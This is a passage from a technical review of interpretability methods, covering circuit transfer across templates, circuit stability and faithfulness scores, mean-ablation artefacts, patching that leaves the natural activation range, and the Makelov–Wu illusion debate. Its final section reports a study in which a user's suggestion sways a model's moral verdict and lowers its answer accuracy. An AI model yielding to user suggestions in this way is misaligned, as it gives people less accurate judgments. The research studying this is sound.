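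Franco and colleagues interpreted the signals by having a language model describe the contexts in which each one is strong. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden", where the indirect object is Kelly, four heads mark "Kelly" as the "second item in a parallel pair". An S-inhibition head writes a matching signal at the end of the prompt, and the name mover head attends to the token whose signal matches. When the indirect object comes first, the circuit relies on more general signals about repeated structures.

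This account depends on automatic labels of moderate quality. A second language model used the labels for GPT-2's signals to recognise matching contexts, with a median accuracy of 70%. For 63% of the signals, the labels passed a test of whether they work better on matching contexts than on random ones. Other researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features for repeated names before or after "and", and these features broadly support the account.

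Opposite signals could also come from a single mechanism. If GPT-2 represents "avoid the first name" and "avoid the second name" as two values of one variable, the name mover head should receive different signals for the two name orders even though the algorithm is the same. Previous patching experiments on the S-inhibition heads fit this description. However, the two name orders also involve different heads earlier in the circuit, which a change in the variable's value alone doesn't explain.

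The evidence for separate mechanisms is weaker in Pythia-160M. Franco and colleagues compared typical circuits for two templates, one about people "working at" a place and one about people "commuting to" it. The prompts had fallen into different groups, but most signals matched closely and came from the same heads, with only the words changed.

### Rare and common words in a copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* keeps the task and the prompt format constant and changes only how common the words are. Each prompt has five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again. The model must then produce the target. Because the words don't form a sentence, common words can be replaced with rare ones without changing the task.

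In four of the conditions, all 16 distinct words in a prompt come from one frequency band. The study measured frequency in The Pile, the Pythia models' training text. Within each band, the most common words are about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. Each band contains 703 lowercase words, and all four bands have the same distribution of word lengths. A fifth condition draws words from all the bands in proportion to their natural frequency. The counterfactual input replaces the repeated sequence with random words from the same band, so there is nothing to copy.

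The study used ACDC, a search method that tests a model's connections in turn and removes those that hardly affect its predictions. Running the search on three separate samples for each of the five conditions, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

Circuits from different bands look specialised because they share few connections, but most of this difference would have appeared even if the words had all come from a single band. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, while circuits from two samples of the same band had an overlap of only 0.39. The gap between the two kinds of overlap was statistically reliable in all five models but small, between 0.013 and 0.032.

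To see what the differences do, the study took the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that condition and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by about 1 point. Transfer efficiency, the gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on the original one, was about 97%. It was lowest in the smallest model, at 81%.

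Results from swapping activations support the same conclusion. Replacing the residual stream at the final position with one from another prompt led the four larger models to give the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time. Whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference.

A method that cannot detect separate mechanisms would also show high transfer, so the study trained small transformers as a control. A cue at the start of the prompt determined which of two rules applied. One rule required the model to copy a token from the prompt, and the other required it to recall an answer memorised in training. In six models, removing attention heads damaged only the copying and removing MLPs damaged only the recall, so the two rules depended on different parts of the model. The table compares these models with Pythia-1.4b.

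| What varied | Overlap within a condition | Overlap between conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |
| Copying or recall, six small models | 0.79 | 0.21 | −6% |

The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as in this artificial task. The study also repeated the frequency experiment on subject-verb agreement with words of matched length, and transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99%.

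However, circuits did not transfer equally well in both directions. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The study attributes this to circuit size. The circuits for rare words kept more connections, up to 3.2% of the total compared with 2.5% for the most common words, and they included most of the connections that common words need. For agreement, rare words did not consistently produce larger circuits, and circuits from common words transferred better in four of the five models. So even if rare and common words share a mechanism, a small circuit found on common words can lack connections that matter for rare ones.

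### Do the two 2026 papers conflict?

The findings are compatible because the two papers vary different things. Reversing the name order changes the relationships between the words in an IOI sentence, whereas replacing common words with rare ones leaves every relationship in the copying task intact. A model could need different signals for the two name orders and still copy all words the same way.

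The papers also measure different things. ACDC keeps or removes a whole connection at every position in the prompt. If one connection carried different signals for rare and common words, or carried them at different positions, the circuits would still look the same and transfer perfectly. ACC++ can detect such differences in signals, but Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit traced on one name order produces the right answers on the other.

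Franco and colleagues treat systematic differences between traced circuits as evidence of different mechanisms, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that circuits with little overlap performed the same function. The IOI groups line up with the templates, so they aren't an accident of sampling, whereas in that paper only about 1% of the connections specific to one frequency condition appeared in all three samples. But even a systematic difference can be unimportant for the output. Keeping only the signals traced on one name order and testing them on the other would show whether the difference between the IOI groups matters.

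### How stable are circuits and their scores?

Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits change when the data change. They used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients on IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They resampled the original dataset 100 times with replacement, and also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. Circuit error in the table is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

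| What changed | Average overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled inputs | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Rewording the prompts appears to change circuits less than resampling the same prompts does, but the comparison is not quite fair because the paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement. The gap between the first two rows is also surprising, because averages over new samples should vary about as much as averages over resampled data of the same size. The two tests may have differed in some other respect.

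Overlap scores can exaggerate the differences between very small circuits. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits from different search settings contained between 3 and 33 connections. Two circuits with six connections each have an overlap of only 0.71 even if they share five. This model's IOI circuits also failed to reproduce its answer on at least 69% of inputs, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that work well.

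Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, none of the five Pythia models had an overlap that high, even between new samples from the same frequency condition. Yet circuits from different samples were about equally accurate on each other's test data, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.02. Low overlap is therefore a good reason not to interpret individual connections, but it is not a sign that the model's mechanism varies.

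Franco and colleagues suggest that circuits may also be unstable because different prompts use different circuits and each dataset contains a different mixture of prompts. This may partly explain the instability in IOI, but it can't fully explain the results for the copying task, where circuits varied even though all prompts had the same form and came from the same frequency band.

Faithfulness scores can also change while the circuit stays the same. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations of test settings, and it retested the published IOI circuit in several ways. In the original test, which replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages at specified positions, the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Replacing individual connections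 instead raised the median to well over 100%, although this version best matches the published hypothesis. Replacing activations at every position lowered the scores, and activations from single counterfactual sentences generally gave lower scores than averages did.

The score also depended on word order. It was consistently higher when the subject came first in the opening clause, so a dataset with more such sentences would make the same circuit look more faithful. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the prompts' scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

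Differences between circuits can also coincide with differences in behaviour. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, sorted addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits, from one to eight, in each of the two numbers. For each type, he scored the importance of more than 79,000 connections in Gemma-2 2B. He then compared the rankings between types by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

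With a threshold of 0.6, the 64 types formed about five groups. For example, problems with a longer first number were grouped separately from those with a longer second number. The model was also more accurate at adding a long number and a short one when the long number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. A model that applied one general method of addition should be equally accurate in either order.

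The number of groups depends on the threshold, ranging from one group at 0.4 to a separate group for every type at 1. Sun also didn't test whether the important connections for one type work on another. The rankings could differ because the model uses another method, or because it uses the same method less successfully on harder problems. The accuracy gap makes a real difference more plausible here than in the copying task, where the four larger Pythia models were at least 92.9% accurate in every band.

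### Averages that contain the template

Replacing activations with averages can build a template into a circuit before the researcher interprets anything. Suppose that all prompts have the same length. Let aᵢ(x) be a component's activation at position i on input x, μᵢ its average at that position, and μ its average over all positions. Then

aᵢ(x) = μ + (μᵢ − μ) + (aᵢ(x) − μᵢ)

The second term depends only on the position in the template. Replacing the activation with μᵢ keeps this term, while replacing it with μ removes it.

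If the only verb in a ten-token template is always the fourth token, a feature that has the value 5 at verbs and 0 elsewhere will average 5 at that position. Replacing the feature with that average changes nothing, so the circuit will seem complete without it, even if the model can't do the task without information about where the verb is. Replacing the feature with its average over all positions, 0.5, would show whether it matters.

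Researchers searching for circuits of sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 9B have used averages for each position and selected features separately at each token of the template. If every prompt in a task contains Python code, such a circuit needs no features that identify the text as Python, because the averages already supply that information. This keeps the circuit small and focused on what varies between prompts, but the circuit then explains only how the model does the task once it has recognised the language and the layout.

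Miller and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a tiny transformer built to compute what share of the preceding characters are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for all inputs. Swapping in an activation from another input leaves that information intact, so the connection doesn't count as part of the circuit. It does count if the test sets the connection to zero instead, because that destroys the information.

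An earlier study graded three search methods based on swapping activations, but it used the zeroing circuit as the right answer, and all three appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score connections and graded all three against the circuit for swapped activations, which they all recovered perfectly.

The same position can hold different kinds of word in two templates, so researchers need new averages when they test a circuit on another template. These averages also supply the new template's structure, so a good score means that the selected components are sufficient when the rest of the model still provides that structure.

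### Scoring a circuit on another template

A researcher can detect both errors by finding a circuit on one template, scoring it on another, and comparing it with a circuit found on the second template. RAVEL's split by template tests whether a feature works in new wording, but it doesn't compare that feature with one trained on the new wording.

In one small example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested Pythia-160M on the standard copying task and on a version without the ten words between the target and the repeated sequence. The table shows accuracy in percent.

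| Tested on | Circuit from short prompts | Circuit from standard prompts | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 82.7 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Standard prompts | 80.4 | 92.4 | 98.7 |

The circuit found on short prompts and the one found on standard prompts had an overlap of only 0.54. The standard-prompt circuit did better on short prompts than the short-prompt circuit did, so the difference in structure is not evidence that short prompts need their own mechanism. On standard prompts, the short-prompt circuit was 12 points less accurate than the standard-prompt circuit, so it contains much but not all of what the longer prompts require.

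The study summarises the experiment as a transfer efficiency of 96.7%. This is the average share of its accuracy that each circuit kept on the other kind of prompt (80.4 / 82.7 and 88.9 / 92.4). The average doesn't show the 12-point gap between the two circuits on the same test (80.4 against 92.4), because it compares each circuit with itself on a different test. Comparing the two circuits on the same test also avoids confusing a poor circuit with a difficult set of prompts.

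A transferred circuit that does much worse than the local one may be specific to the template it was found on, or it may just be smaller. Researchers should therefore compare circuits with similar numbers of connections, or compare them at several sizes, as *MIB* does. If the local circuit also fails, the search method may be the problem, and the test can't show whether the mechanisms differ.

The score should measure how closely the circuit matches the full model, as CMD does in *MIB*. On TripleIO, the old IOI circuit had a much larger logit difference in favour of the right name than the model did, so ranking circuits by logit difference would have counted a clear mismatch as a success.

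The result also depends on which connections the researcher keeps when testing the circuit. Some studies keep all outgoing connections of every selected component, including those that the search rejected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tried this with the connections common to all five frequency conditions. In Pythia-1.4b, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher than with only the selected connections. Under this lenient test, nearly any two circuits that involve the same heads would seem interchangeable.

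The researcher also needs at least two circuits from separate samples of each template, because the difference between them shows how much circuits vary when the template stays the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used three samples per condition and recommends at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Finding its 75 circuits took about 736 GPU hours, or roughly ten hours each.

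## Do findings on constructed inputs hold for natural text?

A circuit that transfers from one template to another may still fail on natural text. Corpus sentences tend to be longer than constructed ones, with rarer words, more complex grammar and more cues that compete for the same prediction. An IOI sentence names two people and repeats one of the names, while a newspaper paragraph may mention six people and refer to most of them by pronouns.

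Patching also causes a shift in the activations. A patched run combines values from two inputs, and perhaps no single input produces that combination. Using natural sentences doesn't prevent this, so researchers have to check for it separately from the shift between constructed inputs and natural text.

### Averages over the wrong sentences

The average effect of a patch can be very different on template sentences than on a corpus. Suppose patching a component has an effect of 0.8 when only one noun could be the subject of the verb and 0.2 when several could. If 90% of the template sentences have only one possible subject, the average effect on them is 0.74. If only 30% of the corpus sentences do, the average effect on the corpus is 0.38.

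Held-out scores on the benchmarks don't measure whether findings hold for natural text. The test sentences for CausalGym and for IOI in *MIB* also come from templates, and RAVEL takes some of its counterfactual inputs, but no base inputs, from Wikipedia.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning about relying on one kind of text. They collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, a language model from 2018, and looked for what the sentences had in common. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

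This neuron was not unusual. Across four datasets, neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each. Two annotators both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons they examined and for 82% of randomly chosen directions, but for only 14% of random sets of sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the geometry of the activations. The four datasets occupy largely separate regions of activation space, and sentences that lie close together there tend to be similar. The sentences with the highest activations along any direction therefore resemble each other, even if the direction doesn't encode what they share.

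Some patterns did hold across datasets. In the novels, 27.0% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. In one set of Wikipedia passages, 22.7% did, and 5.9% of pairs had the same trend in both datasets. That is about twice what unrelated trends would produce, but most trends in either dataset did not hold in the other.

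The study did not use patching, so it shows that a component's label can depend on the dataset, but not that its effect can. A label based on one template carries the same risk. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses prompts from at least two parts of The Pile for each neuron to reduce this risk, but acknowledges that a neuron may still be most active in only one kind of text.

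### Editing sentences from a corpus

Researchers can keep the control of a minimal pair by changing one property of a real sentence. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) did this in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, using two collections of Spanish text annotated with grammatical structure. Their program changes the gender or number of a noun, then uses the annotations to find and change the words that must agree with it. "El programador talentoso escribió el código" ("The talented programmer wrote the code") becomes "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". The second "el" stays the same because it agrees with "código".

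For n sentences, they estimated the average effect of gender on a model's activation r at the noun as

(1/n) Σ [r(masculine version) − r(feminine version)]

In a multilingual version of BERT, the vectors calculated from the two collections of corpus text pointed in similar directions. The same calculation on 2,740 pairs from two template datasets, WinoBias and Winogender, gave a vector with low cosine similarity to the ones from corpus text.

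So an average over templates can misrepresent the average over natural sentences, even when every pair changes the intended property. It is less clear which difference between the datasets caused the discrepancy. The template sentences were machine translations from English, and Amini and colleagues had inserted "handsome" or "pretty" before the nouns to force the right gender. The comparison also covers activations, not the effects of patching, so it doesn't show how much a circuit's score would change.

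Editing real sentences gives up the guarantee that each pair is correct. A native speaker judged 73% of 100 sampled edits to be grammatical (95% interval 64% to 82%). Patching with the ungrammatical pairs could partly measure how the model reacts to bad grammar. The method also needs rules for every property, and some words cannot be edited. For example, the Spanish noun "puente" (bridge) is always masculine, so the experiments on gender used only nouns for people and animals.

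Only one sentence in each pair comes from the corpus, and the edited one can be very unlikely. For example, the program turns "The woman gave birth to 6 babies" into a sentence about a man. Amini and colleagues accept such sentences because they separate grammatical gender from meaning, which isn't possible with unedited text. Probes that predicted gender from a whole sentence's activation were more than 90% accurate on the original text, but only about 60% accurate once the data included the edited versions. The probes had probably relied on other words that tend to occur with masculine or feminine nouns.

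### Finding behaviours in unlabelled text

Anyone who edits sentences still has to choose a property in advance. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* by using a clustering method to find narrow behaviours automatically, such as predicting the comma in a date. They then build a circuit of SAE features for each of thousands of behaviours.

These behaviours come with single inputs instead of pairs, so there is no counterfactual activation to insert. Marks and colleagues set each feature to zero instead. If m is the measure of the output and a the feature's activation, the effect on input x is

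m(x with a = 0) − m(x)

They estimate this effect with gradients, as in attribution patching. Setting an SAE feature to zero is less drastic than setting an attention head's output to zero, because most features are already inactive on any given token. But without a minimal pair, other properties of the text are not held constant, so the circuit for commas in dates can include features that recognise English or a list of numbers as well as features that respond to the date.

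Positions in natural sentences also don't line up from one example to the next. For template data, Marks and colleagues average a feature's effects at each position across examples. For other text, they add up the feature's effects over all positions in a sentence before averaging across examples. As in ordinary EAP, the result doesn't show where in the sentence the feature matters, and positive and negative effects can cancel.

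Sparse Feature Circuits scores its circuits for subject-verb agreement on constructed pairs. About 100 features in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma-2 2B accounted for most of the behaviour, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 and 50,000 neurons to account for half. This is good evidence that features give smaller circuits than neurons on agreement templates. We can infer little from it about how complete the circuits for automatically found behaviours are, because the method has no pairs or matching positions for those behaviours.

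### How a patch leaves the natural range

Using more natural inputs can worsen the shift in activations. Two unrelated corpus sentences differ at nearly every position, so a patch between them mixes activations that have less in common than those from a minimal pair. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement, and their results suggested that the choice of corruption affects how unnatural the patched state is.

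Patches between similar inputs can also produce unnatural activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this with a geometric argument in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers, and that all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle. A patch that takes the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre. They prove that there is always some pair of natural activations for which a patch gives a result outside the natural range, unless this range is a box with sides parallel to the patched dimensions.

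Replacing the whole activation avoids this problem within that activation. But activations at other positions still come from the base input, so the model's overall state may be new.

Grant and colleagues also measured the shift for three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and patching a subspace found by a version of DAS. In each case, the changed activations were farther from natural activations than natural activations were from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid, because the unnatural part of an activation may not affect the model's computation.

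### A direction that works through an inactive pathway

An unnatural activation can mislead researchers by producing exactly the answer they expect. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda explain how this can happen when patching a single direction. The direction combines two parts:

- a disconnected part, which differs between the two inputs but can't affect the output
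- a dormant part, which could affect the output but has the same value on both inputs

Patching the disconnected part or the dormant part alone doesn't change the output. A patch along their sum moves the dormant part by an amount that depends on the difference in the disconnected part, and this movement changes the output.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The third unit determines the output, the first is disconnected because its weight is 0, and the second is dormant because its value is always 0. If the base input is x = 1 and the counterfactual input is x = 5, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction that combines the first two units, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1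 = 5, which is the counterfactual answer, even though the third unit still has its base value.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using IOI sentences that differ in the order of the two names. They used DAS to find one direction for name order in the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations are disconnected. They treated directions in the residual stream as disconnected if the three name mover heads can't use them to compute where to attend.

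The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names, as a percentage of its original value. A value above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Patched activation | Fall in logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: one direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: the direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
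| MLP: all hidden values | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: one direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: the direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: all values | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect in the MLP but little of it in the residual stream. Replacing all of the MLP's hidden values slightly strengthened the right answer, so the layer doesn't normally carry the signal that the single direction seemed to reveal. The residual-stream direction was also close to the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of about 0.78. Makelov and colleagues also checked this direction on ordinary web text.

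Testing on new sentences didn't reveal the problem, even though their names, places, objects and templates were absent from training. An effective direction existed even after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, so being able to steer the answer from this layer doesn't depend on anything the layer has learned.

### The reply and what it settles

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations usually vary along disconnected directions too, so a genuine representation can have a disconnected part. Removing that part would then weaken the patch even if the model uses the direction.

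They illustrate this with the copying network. The direction (0, 0, 1) contains only the third unit, which carries the signal. Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the intended change, so the test appears to reject a genuine direction.

However, the 20% depends on using the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch the whole line the remainder points along, which means scaling it back to length 1. In the copying network, the rescaled patch gives an output of 5 for both the genuine and the misleading direction, because a network with one output has only one connected direction. The example therefore shows that the test can fail to separate genuine directions from misleading ones, but not that the rescaled test rejects genuine ones. Makelov and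 colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden units makes the two directions swap roles.

Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction reversed only 4.2% of the answers, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when the probabilities have barely changed. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%.

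The average logit difference in the IOI result is about 3.5, so a 46.7% fall reduces the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1. This is a substantial effect for one direction, though the model still usually prefers the right name. Makelov and colleagues note that three such components together could reverse the answer.

The criticism of their second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, is stronger. They trained a separate direction on each pair of facts and measured its effect on that same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only learn to return the counterfactual answer, and would probably fail on other facts. Training on many facts and testing on others would better show how often DAS finds misleading directions in practice.

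The two groups agree on where GPT-2 carries name order. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, DAS reversed the answer in about 70% of cases in the residual stream after layer 8, but in only 4% in the MLP. They disagree on whether a direction that works through a normally inactive pathway is a misleading result or a discovery about the network. Whether it is misleading depends partly on what it is used to claim. The patch in the MLP shows that researchers can control the answer from that layer, but it is poor evidence that the model normally uses that layer to produce the answer.

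The exchange also leaves researchers without a decisive test for whether a direction is misleading. A direction can have more effect than the whole activation without being misleading, as the residual-stream direction did. Two genuine signals in the MLP could cancel each other, so that patching one has an effect but replacing all the MLP's values does not. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their results suggest that every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

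### Telling harmless shifts from harmful ones

Grant and colleagues place these cases in a wider classification of shifts as harmless or harmful. A shift v in the activations is harmless for a layer with weights W if Wv = 0, because then W(h + v) = Wh for every activation h. A harmful shift activates a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

In one small constructed network, a score above zero means class A. A patch that adds the average difference between the two classes moves both class B inputs into class A, but for one of them, the entire positive score comes from a unit that no natural input activates. The patch can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the patched input switches to a third class when a separate context value rises above 0.75. Normally, that value has no such effect below 1. A test that used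 only low context values would miss this switch.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a second term to the DAS loss:

total loss = DAS loss + ε × distance to natural activations

The second term's target is an average over natural activations that have the variable values the patch is supposed to produce. With a small ε, the term brought the patched activations of a 7-billion-parameter model closer to natural ones without lowering the patch's accuracy. In a synthetic task, training on the distance alone reduced the shift from 0.032 to 0.007 on the paper's measure. The resulting directions also worked better on classes not used in training.

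A smaller shift makes a hidden pathway less likely but doesn't rule it out. For some patches, a natural target may not exist. If a researcher changes only the continent of Paris to Asia, no real city has the required combination of attributes.

Grant and colleagues leave open how to tell in general whether a shift is harmful. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026) describes one obstacle, which is that researchers don't know which patches in a real network succeed for the right reason.

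### Long answers without matching words

Most experiments on templates measure the model's prediction of a single next word. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the two prompts in a pair usually lead to different texts. The hundredth word of one response then has no counterpart in the other, so neither the outputs nor the activations can be matched word by word.

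Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, a paper from October, solve this by keeping the response fixed. They use descriptions of real moral conflicts and ask whether the author is in the wrong. The counterfactual prompt adds one sentence in which the user suggests that the author is. The experiment has four steps:

1. Generate one response to each prompt.
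2. Run the model on each response after both prompts, and record the probabilities of the next token at every position.
3. Measure how much the two sets of probabilities differ, using the KL divergence, which is 0 if they are identical.
4. Replace selected activations under one prompt with those from the same position under the other, and measure how much of the divergence disappears.

The patches line up because the response has the same tokens in both runs. The final question can be matched too, since it follows the suggestion and has the same wording in both prompts. The measure of success is

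recovery = 1 − (divergence after patching) / (divergence before patching)

To decide which tokens to patch, Im and colleagues trained a small network to edit activations so that the model behaved as if it had received the other prompt. The most important edits were often at the question and at "filler" tokens, such as line breaks, indentation and punctuation. Patching the model's own activations at both groups of tokens then recovered 16.2% of the change in Gemma-4-E4B and 19.3% in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The filler tokens alone recovered 11.4% in Gemma, and the question alone recovered 11.3% in DeepSeek.

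These patches recovered about 2 to 8 times as much of the change as patching the same number of random tokens, so the selected tokens carry information about the suggestion. But more than 80% of the change remains unexplained. This may be because patching doesn't alter whether the prompt contains the suggestion, so later layers can still respond to its presence or absence.

The experiment also shows that making activations look more natural isn't enough to reproduce the change in output. Im and colleagues trained one editing network to reproduce the activations from the other prompt and another on the output probabilities. The first matched the activations more closely, but in DeepSeek it recovered only 20.4% of the change in output, compared with 47.8% for the second, and in Gemma it made the output less like the target. A small remaining error in the activations can evidently affect the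 output more than a large one, depending on its direction.

Keeping the response fixed reintroduces a shift in the inputs, because in half of the runs the model continues a text that it wrote after the other prompt and might never have written after this one. The method can show that the suggestion makes a word more likely at a certain point, but it can't directly show how the model's own argument would have developed from there. This matters because the suggestion also lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek's final answers from 72.3% to 62.5%. To test whether a patch reverses this effect, researchers would have to let the patched model write its own response, and the positions would no longer match from the first different word onward.
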